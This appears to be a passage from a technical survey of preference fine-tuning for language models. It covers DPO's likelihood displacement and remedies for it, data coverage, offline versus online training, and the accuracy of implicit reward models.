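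### Pushing down an unlikely response

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) examine where the lost probability goes, starting from the softmax function that turns logits into probabilities. Once two responses differ, the policy predicts their next tokens from different contexts, so training usually lowers the probability of a rejected token without directly raising that of a preferred token in the same context.

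Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. A step of size 1 on the logits lowers the rejected token's logit by 0.99 and raises each of the others by its own probability, so the most likely token's logit rises most. The new probabilities are 0.893, 0.055, 0.049 and 0.002. The rejected token could lose at most 0.01, so most of the first token's gain comes from the two middle tokens, which lose almost half of their probability even though neither was rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is worst when the rejected token is already unlikely. If training pushes down the first token instead, the probabilities become 0.749, 0.126, 0.113 and 0.012, and all three of the others gain.

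They looked for the effect in models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from existing datasets. During DPO they tracked the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these became less likely, while the model's top-ranked token at each position along the chosen response became more likely. The total log-probability of these top-ranked tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. A policy that concentrates this much probability on its top-ranked token easily falls into repeating phrases, and the probability goes to whatever was already most likely before training.

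The simplified model treats a network's features as fixed. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defends this assumption by pointing out that several effects the model predicts also appear in real fine-tuning. For models that read images as well as text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the problem to rejected responses that the model already identifies as bad. DPO gives less weight to pairs containing these responses, but the reduction is often too small to limit the rejected response's gradient sufficiently.

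Squeezing best explains results on ready-made datasets, because their rejected responses came from other models and are often unlikely from the start. It can't fully explain the lost refusals, because the models that lost them had written both answers in each pair. The similarity between the two answers seems to matter more in that case, although squeezing may still contribute, since even a response that starts out likely becomes unlikely after enough training.

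Ren and Sutherland propose running the supervised stage on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected responses are no longer improbable when DPO lowers their probability. Before DPO, the resulting model is slightly worse than one trained the usual way, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six epochs, the figures were 67% and 54%, so the size of the gain depends a lot on the judge.

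### When the fall is harmless

Optimizing the RLHF objective can itself cause some displacement. In the three-response example, the optimal policy made the second response slightly less likely because the third was better still. A chosen response is only the better of two, and among all possible responses there is usually one better than both. The supervised stage can also increase the measured displacement if it trains on the chosen responses themselves. Their exact wording then becomes unusually likely, and DPO may shift some of that probability to other good answers.

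*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a more general rule. A gradient step makes a response more likely if that response truly wins more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it wins less often. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's successes in general instruction-following that likelihood displacement is often benign there. A drop in the likelihood of the chosen responses is therefore a reason to read samples from the trained policy, but it doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong.

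### What the remedies add to the loss

Let $q_w$ and $q_l$ be the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The table shows five losses applied to the pair from the start of this section, with $\beta = 1$. "Displaced" is the outcome with probabilities 0.02 and 0.0005, and "intended" is the one with 0.20 and 0.005.

| Method | Loss on a pair | Start | Displaced | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
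| DPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta(q_w - q_l))$ | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | $-\log \sigma(\beta(q_w - q_l) - \beta\lambda \max(0, -q_w))$ | 0.69 | 5.06 | 0.05 |
| Supervised term, $\lambda = 1$ | DPO loss $- \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ | 3.00 | 3.96 | 1.66 |
| Cal-DPO | $-\log \sigma(q_w - q_l) + (q_w - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2 + (q_l + \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ | 1.19 | 21.35 | 3.34 |
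| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.75$ | $-\log \sigma(\beta(q_w - f q_l))$ | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference policy. This adds another constant to tune, $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss on the displaced outcome would still fall, to 0.22. The penalty also applies when the drop in likelihood is harmless.

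Adding a supervised term to the loss penalises any drop in the chosen response's probability. In this example, a weight above about 0.4 gives the displaced outcome a higher loss than the starting policy. The term also trains the policy to copy the chosen responses regardless of their quality, which limits how far it can improve on them. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the refusal rate from dropping, but filtering raised the rate more.

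*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives each log-ratio its own target, as SPPO does. Ideally the target is the true reward divided by $\beta$. Because only a preference label is available, the method sets the reward to ½ for the chosen response and −½ for the rejected one. This adds no constant to tune, but the targets are somewhat arbitrary. At the RLHF optimum, a log-ratio equals $r/\beta - \log Z(x)$, and the target omits $\log Z(x)$. The probability of every chosen response is also meant to rise by the same factor, whether the response was preferred narrowly or strongly. At $\beta = 1$, the target is so small that the loss counts even the intended outcome as an overshoot.

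In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ below 1. This favours the intended outcome only slightly, and the displaced outcome still lowers the loss unless $f$ is below 0.35. They prove that, after one step, the chosen responses' average log-probability differs from its value after a DPO step by $1 - f$ times a quantity that depends on $g_w \cdot g_l$. This quantity was positive for 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs, as expected when the two responses are alike. By the same calculation, they predict that the policy will separate the pairs less well, so they recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. Scaling the rejected reward also means that $\beta \log Z(x)$ no longer cancels, which breaks the link to the RLHF objective.

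Weakening the downward push on rejected responses may also hurt generalisation. According to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), that push may be part of the reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

### Better answers or only better curves?

Xiao and colleagues compared three of these remedies with DPO on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to the dataset's chosen response.

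| Loss | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| DPO-Positive | 58.8 | 57.9 |
| DPO with supervised term | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| Cal-DPO | 59.4 | 64.6 |

The supervised term made the output worse on both tasks, and DPO-Positive helped on one and hurt on the other. Cal-DPO kept the chosen responses' implicit rewards positive and also produced better text. Its advantage was clearer in mathematics, where a chosen response is often the one correct solution, so making it less likely is especially harmful. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its GSM8K score from 28% to 22%, while Cal-DPO raised it to 35%. Cal-DPO's inventors ran these comparisons themselves, and their tables give no error margins. Yang, Jiang and colleagues likewise report that DPO-Shift beats DPO on a chat benchmark and in direct comparisons.

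In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace displacement to the KL penalty. They prove that DPO's loss also follows from an objective that penalises drift only on the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every response in it, the best policy under that objective cuts each response in the dataset to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. This limit is where the KL penalty's generating function, $t \log t$, is lowest, with $t$ the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its reference probability. Their loss, SquaredPO, uses $\frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$ instead, which is lowest at $t = 1$, so a response's score becomes $\beta (\log t)/t$. At $\beta = 0.01$, with the chosen response's probability unchanged, a margin of 3 requires the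 rejected response to become about 70 times less likely, compared with $10^{130}$ times under DPO. They prove that a minimum at 1 or above is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

In one experiment, the Llama 3 8B chat model was trained on Reddit summaries for four epochs. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in every later one, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO had already reduced the displacement after one epoch, but its answers were no better than DPO's. It scored 29.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 29.6%, and their MT-Bench scores were almost identical.

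The difference appeared with longer training. Against the starting model, DPO's summaries won 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed at about 51% throughout. Pipano and colleagues had not tuned the settings for their own loss, so tuning might improve its results. But DPO after one epoch did at least as well as SquaredPO at any point, which suggests that in this experiment the new loss mainly prevented the harm from training for too long.

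## How much does it matter which answers the data contain?

Preference training can move probability to responses that no labeller has judged, and the DPO loss doesn't depend on which of them gain. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The dataset holds one pair, in which the first response beat the second. If the trained policy gives these two responses the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

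$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big),$$

which is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$. A policy with probabilities 1, 0 and 0 achieves this, and so does one with 0.1, 0 and 0.9. RLHF can't produce the second policy, because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by some factor, and zero times any factor is zero.

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object to this example because its single label makes the pair unanimous, which already causes trouble for DPO. But even when labellers disagree, the DPO loss doesn't determine the probability of a third response that is missing from the data. If 73% of labellers prefer the first response and $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest when the odds between the first two are 2.7 to 1. Probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0 for the three responses satisfy this, and so do 0.073, 0.027 and 0.9. Collecting more labels on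 the same pair wouldn't distinguish between these policies.

Xu and colleagues also prove that every policy RLHF can reach with a reward model that fits the labels minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't reach some of the policies that minimise it. The second claim depends on the exact zero in the reference policy, which a real language model never has. Suppose the reference gives the third response a probability of one in a million. RLHF then gives it 0.9, and the first response 0.1, if the reward model scores it about 1.5 points higher than the first at $\beta = 0.1$, or 15 points at $\beta = 1$. The labels don't rule out such scores, since nobody compared the third response with the others. RLHF is therefore safer than DPO only if its reward model doesn't greatly overrate unfamiliar text.

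In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, the reward model overrated some responses that were missing from the data. PPO still gave these responses low probabilities because of its KL penalty, but DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23.

### Coverage everywhere, or only near the reference

Song and colleagues state this difference as a theorem about coverage. They assume that the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy. Global coverage means that the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is at most a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every response and every policy $\pi$. For any response, some policy produces it with probability 1, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. Local coverage requires the ratio to be bounded, by $C_\kappa$, only for policies whose KL divergence from the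 reference is at most $\kappa$.

They show that DPO can fail without global coverage even when its implicit reward has a small average squared error $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses. Suppose the implicit reward is 0.1 too low for every response in the data, after allowing for the usual constant for each prompt. At $\beta = 0.1$, these responses then have $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ times their optimal probabilities. Probabilities must sum to one, so the other 63% goes to responses outside the data. If the reference policy never produces those responses, the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity. A similar construction shows that IPO can fail too.

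RLHF avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. Let the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. The RLHF policy does at least as well on the learned objective as the reference policy, which has no penalty and an average score of at least $-R$. The RLHF policy's average score is at most $R$, so its penalty can't exceed $2R$, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

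Coverage within this distance is then enough. With $\kappa = 2R/\beta$, the shortfalls from the best value of the objective are at most

$$\text{DPO: } \text{constant} \times C_{\text{glo}} \sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{RLHF: } \text{constant} \times C_\kappa \sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

In both cases, the proof uses the coverage constant to limit how much larger the error can be on the trained policy's responses than on the reference policy's.

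The result requires bounded reward scores. Without them, RLHF fails on the same example. Song and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, while nothing similar limits DPO's log-ratios. The size of the constants is a bigger concern. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\kappa$ is 20, and a policy at that distance can make a response $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times as likely as under the reference. The RLHF bound is better than DPO's but still far too loose to guarantee anything about an actual model.

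DPO also works far better in practice than the theory about responses missing from the data would suggest, because what a network learns from one response changes its probabilities for others. Song and colleagues give each of three responses two features: $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$. Let the true rewards be 1, 5.5 and 10, a linear function of the features, and let the policy's log-probabilities be linear in them too. (The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst.) Labels on the first two responses reveal a reward difference of 4.5, and the features imply that the third is better than the second by another 4.5. Starting from equal probabilities, DPO with $\beta = 10$ ends at 0.20, 0.31 and 0.49. In this benign case of likelihood displacement, both responses in the data become less likely, and the probability moves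 to a better response that no labeller saw.

Song and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 responses and 16 shared features, and DPO and an online method had the same outcome. When they removed the shared features, DPO still raised the average probability of unseen responses but could not distinguish good ones from bad.

### Two ways to limit the drift

HyPO, short for hybrid preference optimisation, adds to DPO the penalty that the theorem credits for RLHF's advantage. Song and colleagues minimise

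$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

HyPO's DPO term uses the fixed preference pairs. To compute the gradient of the KL term, the policy generates new responses at every step, and HyPO applies the policy-gradient formula with each response's log-ratio in place of a reward. These responses need no labels, so HyPO needs no reward model or value network, but unlike DPO, it must generate text during training.

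On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. The win rate gain was 4 points with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning the last four layers of the Llama 3 8B chat model gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. These gains come from unlabelled samples alone, which is good evidence that unmeasured drift causes part of DPO's weakness. Drift can't explain all of it, because HyPO remained below published PPO results on the summaries. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

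Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty itself is too weak, since a policy within a modest KL distance can still make some responses enormously more likely. Their method, χPO, stays entirely offline and adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Writing $t = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the chi-squared part is, up to constants, the average of $t$ over the policy's responses, where the KL divergence averages $\log t$. The derivation for *f*-divergences then turns DPO's score $\beta \log t$ into

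$$\beta\,(t + \log t).$$

χPO includes the KL term because this derivation doesn't work with the chi-squared penalty alone. It also clips each pair's margin to a range set by the largest possible reward.

χPO behaves like DPO when a response has become much less likely than under the reference model, because $\log t$ dominates. When a response has become much more likely, $t$ dominates and the score rises far faster than in DPO. For a pair with a reward gap of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$, if the rejected response stays at its reference probability, DPO makes the chosen response about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model, and χPO makes it about 9 times as likely.

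This restraint buys a stronger guarantee. Pick any policy $\pi^\dagger$ as a standard, and let $C^\dagger$ be the average of $\pi^\dagger(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the responses that $\pi^\dagger$ writes. With $n$ labelled pairs and a well-chosen $\beta$, χPO's true average reward falls short of that of $\pi^\dagger$ by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C^\dagger / n}.$$

The standard is the only policy whose coverage affects this bound, whereas comparable bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. A standard that always writes a response with reference probability 0.001 has $C^\dagger = 1000$. One that keeps the better half of the reference's output has $C^\dagger = 2$, so the same bound requires 1/500 as many pairs. χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, and not much worse than the reference.

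The conditions are demanding. The policy class has to contain the optimum, the best $\beta$ depends on quantities unknown in advance, and the constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. χPO also raises the probability of rare, high-reward responses less than DPO does. If the best response has a reference probability of 0.001 and beats all the others by a reward of 1, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal DPO policy produces it 96% of the time and the ideal χPO policy less than 1% of the time. This caution is sensible when there is little evidence for a rare response, but it gives up reward if the response really is better.

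Huang and colleagues also show that adding a supervised term to DPO, one of the remedies for displacement, doesn't provide this guarantee for language models. They prove that no offline method can provide it when preferences don't come from a reward function.

### The same loss, offline and online

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested five explanations for the gap, mostly with the IPO loss. One was that offline data has poorer coverage. If coverage explained the whole gap, an offline method trained on the right responses would match an online one.

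Tang and colleagues used four datasets: summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, they used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judgement, both to relabel all the pairs and to evaluate the policies. They trained the offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs. At every training step, the policy generated two responses to each prompt, the smaller model chose the better one, and an IPO step updated the policy on that comparison. Both policies were T5 models with 770 million parameters. Each policy's score was how often the large preference model preferred its responses to those of a strong fixed opponent.

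As the KL divergence from the supervised model grew, win rates rose and then fell, because each policy eventually exploited errors in its training signal. At a given KL divergence, the online policy was generally better, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. Its lead was clearer on the summary and helpfulness datasets than on the other two. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap, because the offline results pooled many learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online runs used a single configuration that earlier work had tuned on the summaries.

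To test coverage, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run as an offline dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. In random order, they gave little improvement over the original offline data, except on the Chatbot Arena comparisons, where they nearly matched the online run. Light shuffling did no harm. The policy seems to benefit from training on responses at about the time it would write them itself.

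This doesn't contradict the bounds from Song and colleagues, which apply to policies that already fit the reward well and don't describe how gradient descent reaches that fit. The squeezing effect may partly explain the result, because it is worst when the current policy already assigns a low probability to the rejected response, as is often the case in shuffled pairs.

Higher-quality responses didn't help either. Tang and colleagues generated both responses in each pair with the finished online policy and relabelled them with the large preference model. An offline policy trained on these pairs barely improved on the supervised model, even though the online policy was excellent. According to the theory behind IPO, the trained policy should improve on whatever policy produced the data. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails here because it assumes the data cover every response.

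Another explanation was that the online method does better because its preference model judges responses more accurately. The smaller preference model did label pairs more accurately than a policy of the same size, with 70% to 90% accuracy on its training data against a peak of about 70% for offline policies. But offline policies that classified pairs more accurately didn't write better responses. Online policies ordered the dataset's pairs correctly slightly less than half the time, yet wrote better responses than the offline policies. Offline training raises accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, often by lowering the probability of both responses but lowering the rejected one's further. Online training keeps moving on to new pairs, so the policy never learns to order the old ones well, but each step acts on text that the policy itself writes.

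Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with supervised training on the winner of each pair, to test whether offline training did worse because IPO pushes responses down. Online training still beat offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena comparisons. But training on the shuffled online data now did as well as online training, so coverage does explain the difference for this loss. The order of the data seems to matter mainly for losses that push responses down, as we would expect if squeezing were the cause.

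Increasing the policy size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between offline and online training only slowly. The gap narrowed much faster on two of the three tasks tested when offline training used the shuffled online data. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap in large models than the results at 770 million parameters suggest, and current models are far larger than any in these experiments.

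A final set of offline datasets varied which models generated the two responses in each pair. Pairs with at least one response from the supervised model, which is the starting policy, worked better than pairs from two later stages of the online run. A bigger difference in quality between the two responses didn't make up for their distance from the starting policy. The practical advice for a developer who can only train offline is to generate the responses with the starting model.

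### Labelling new samples

That advice covers the beginning of training, but the policy soon moves away from its starting point. Iterated DPO deals with this by collecting new data in each round. The current policy generates responses, a reward model or a person labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. In the REBEL experiments, iterated DPO produced better summaries than DPO on the original human pairs and stayed closer to the supervised model. The labels changed along with the responses, so not all of this gain is due to fresh samples.

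Online AI feedback (OAIF; Guo et al., 2024) shortens each round to a single step. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes it, the policy generates two responses to a prompt, a language model picks the better one, and the policy is updated by one step on an ordinary DPO, IPO or SLiC loss. The language model's judgement comes from outside the offline pairs, whereas the smaller preference model in Tang and colleagues' experiments had learned everything from them.

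A binary choice captures little of what an AI judge could report. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask the judge for scores instead, and train the policy by supervised fine-tuning that gives better responses more weight. They report that the AI's scores agree with people more often than its pairwise choices do, and that the method beats both OAIF and online RLHF.

Fresh labels from a strong judge are expensive. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* is a recent attempt to reduce the number needed.

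*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a policy, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write plans for alignment experiments, with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert judge. Training directly on the expert's scores provides the upper reference point for performance, but the paper treats it as impractical. Its methods instead give the expert's written comments to a cheaper reward model, also Haiku 4.5, which then scores the policy's responses.

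When responses are sampled from the current policy, the judge will rarely see an excellent response that the policy rarely writes. XPO, the method in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), addresses this by adding an exploration bonus to online DPO. Huang and colleagues describe XPO as the mirror image of DPO with a supervised term, because it uses the same term with the sign reversed, which pushes the policy away from familiar responses. This differs from χPO because a policy trained offline should avoid responses that the data doesn't support, since nobody will check them, while one trained online should try some of them, since the judge will evaluate them.

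In a preliminary test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, XPO did better than iterated DPO (XPO with the bonus set to zero) on chat benchmarks and most academic ones. It roughly matched a model trained on four times as much data.

Sampling fresh responses during training isn't always worth the extra work. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared many methods and found that it helps to sample from the current policy and to use a loss that lowers the likelihood of some responses. Methods that do either generally beat offline training that only raises the likelihood of good responses. They attribute this to both techniques making training "mode-seeking", meaning that the policy concentrates on a few high-scoring responses instead of spreading its probability over everything in the data. They also found no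 clear advantage to online training in some cases, such as when the responses that the reward model scores highest are already common in the offline data.

### How fresh do the samples have to be?

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the age of the samples directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B chat model with DPO. Every $s$ steps, they updated the copy of the model that generates the responses, so training is fully online when $s = 1$. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the responses before training began, so even these responses were close to the starting policy, as Tang and colleagues recommend. The reinforcement learning baseline was fully online GRPO.

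For mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and a pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. For general instructions, a public reward model scored several responses, and the best and worst formed the pair. The table gives accuracy on the Math500 problems and the results of two chat benchmarks with GPT-4o as the judge. (The paper's main table of chat results appears to have two columns swapped. The AlpacaEval figures here follow the order that agrees with its later table.)

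| Method | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

With fresh samples, DPO and GRPO perform similarly, and neither is ahead on every benchmark. Moving from offline to semi-online DPO makes a much larger difference. In mathematics, updating the model that generates the responses every 100 steps ($s = 100$) was enough, with 58.9% on Math500. On general instructions, $s = 100$ was unstable, and Arena-Hard scores under this judge were better with fresher samples, with 49.8 at $s = 5$. These results fit the finding that light shuffling does no harm. Semi-online training is also convenient, because a developer can generate all the responses for an interval in parallel.

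Offline training probably hurts performance less in general than it did in the chat experiment. The experiment used only 1,000 prompts, and a full run of 1,500 steps went through them about 47 times. Offline DPO saw the same responses on every pass, while the online runs saw new ones. Choosing the best checkpoint on separate prompts limits the harm from this repetition, but doesn't give offline DPO more varied responses to learn from. All the results also come from one starting model.

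Fresh samples also seem to reduce likelihood displacement. Lanchantin and colleagues added a supervised term to online and semi-online DPO in mathematics and saw no benefit. They attribute this to the chosen responses' log-probabilities not falling much even without the term.

Online training has its own problems. In mathematics, the policy's next-token predictions became much less varied, and response lengths could collapse if the reference policy stayed fixed. On general instructions, responses grew longer over time because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Online DPO on instructions alone also cut the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, since nothing in that training rewarded correct answers. When Lanchantin and colleagues mixed mathematics and instruction prompts in one run, the model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2, about as good as training for each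 separately.

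## How good is the reward function implied by the trained policy?

Developers can use the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy like any other reward model, for example to label new pairs in iterated DPO. The usual test scores both responses in labelled pairs from outside the training set, without generating any text from the policy, and counts how often the chosen response scores higher. A tie counts as half, so guessing gives 50%.

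The implicit reward can be higher for the chosen response even when the policy is more likely to write the rejected one. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −80 and the rejected one −50, and the trained policy gives them −70 and −52. The log-ratios are 10 and −2, so the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, but the trained policy is still about 66 million times more likely to write the rejected one. This pair counts as correct under *reward accuracy* but wrong under *ranking accuracy*, which compares likelihoods.

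### Accuracy away from the training data

The natural baseline for the implicit reward is an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs, with the same loss, from the same starting model. The explicit model scores a response by applying one linear layer to the network's hidden vector for the whole response, while the implicit reward sums the tokens' log-ratios.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward model on three preference datasets, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the three language models.

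| Training data | Own dataset, implicit | Own dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

On data similar to the training data, the implicit and explicit reward models perform about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of runs, by about 3 points on average and 7 at most. The implicit reward also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the model that wrote the responses changed.

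One exception was Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena, where the implicit reward was 60.1% accurate on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, and the explicit model was 56.3% accurate. With the other two training sets, the explicit model was more accurate on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

Even a gap of 3 points matters if the score is used to label new training data. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterated DPO on Gemma-2B, starting from a policy with a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 10.1%. The win rate rose to 13.9% when they chose the pairs with an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% when they used the implicit reward.

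*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, reports a larger difference. The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B, an open model trained with DPO, picked the preferred response in 55.4% of pairs, while an explicit 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series did so in 70.0%. The models had different training data, so these results are more useful for choosing an existing scorer than for comparing the two ways of computing a score.

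### Why the same network gives a worse score

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy's implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect responses even if the policy rarely writes correct ones. The paper therefore rejects the explanation that implicit rewards are poor because the network must also learn to write good responses, which is often harder than recognising them. In the proof, the implicit reward scores every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, while the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy solves a problem once in $10^{20}$ attempts, the trained policy can score every solution above every incorrect response and still practically never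 produce a solution.

The proof shows only that such a policy exists, so the researchers also trained one. The task used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The trained policy, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, generated no valid routes, but its implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones on new graphs 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model.

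Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's reliance on particular tokens. In the simplest case, each response is one token and the network's hidden vectors stay fixed. The implicit reward then depends on a separate trainable vector for each token in the vocabulary. A training pair that prefers "Yes" to "No" changes only the vectors of those two tokens. Any two unseen tokens, such as "Sure" and "Never", gain or lose the same amount of log-probability, so their implicit rewards stay tied and accuracy on them stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward model applies a single trainable vector to the hidden vector of the whole response, so if the network represents "Sure" much like "Yes", the score of "Sure" rises too.

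With longer responses and a fully trainable network, the tie no longer holds exactly, and the implicit reward can favor the wrong response. A training step can lower the reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response. In one experiment, the chosen responses agreed with a statement in the prompt and the rejected ones disagreed, with only four handwritten responses of each kind. Both explicit and implicit reward models were perfect on these wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time. Having so few training responses makes this an extreme case, but an accuracy far below chance shows that the scores moved in the wrong direction.

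The main experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent. For models trained on UltraFeedback, the test of changed wording used paraphrases and translations of UltraFeedback's test responses, and the test of changed subject used maths and code.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
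| UltraFeedback | changed wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | changed subject | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths problems | same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths problems | changed wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths problems | changed subject | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The results for changed wording fit the explanation well. Neither removing the reference policy from the implicit reward nor training the explicit model on the hidden vectors of all tokens explained the gap.

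The implicit reward's 10-point lead on maths and code is harder to interpret, because Lin and colleagues found the opposite. They also trained on UltraFeedback, and on RewardBench's reasoning tasks their explicit Gemma-2B model scored 83.0%, against 71.7% for the implicit reward. They found no large gap on UltraFeedback's own test pairs either. The two studies used different models and settings, so it isn't clear which kind of reward is more accurate on a new subject.

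### Which response would the policy rather write?

Ranking accuracy is lower still. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, by Angelica Chen and colleagues, tested public chat models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and the DPO-trained Zephyr 7B. Most ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. On one set of pairs, four models gave the preferred response the higher total likelihood only 40% to 42% of the time. Preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their total likelihood, but comparing average likelihood per token instead raised the accuracy only to 53% or 54%.

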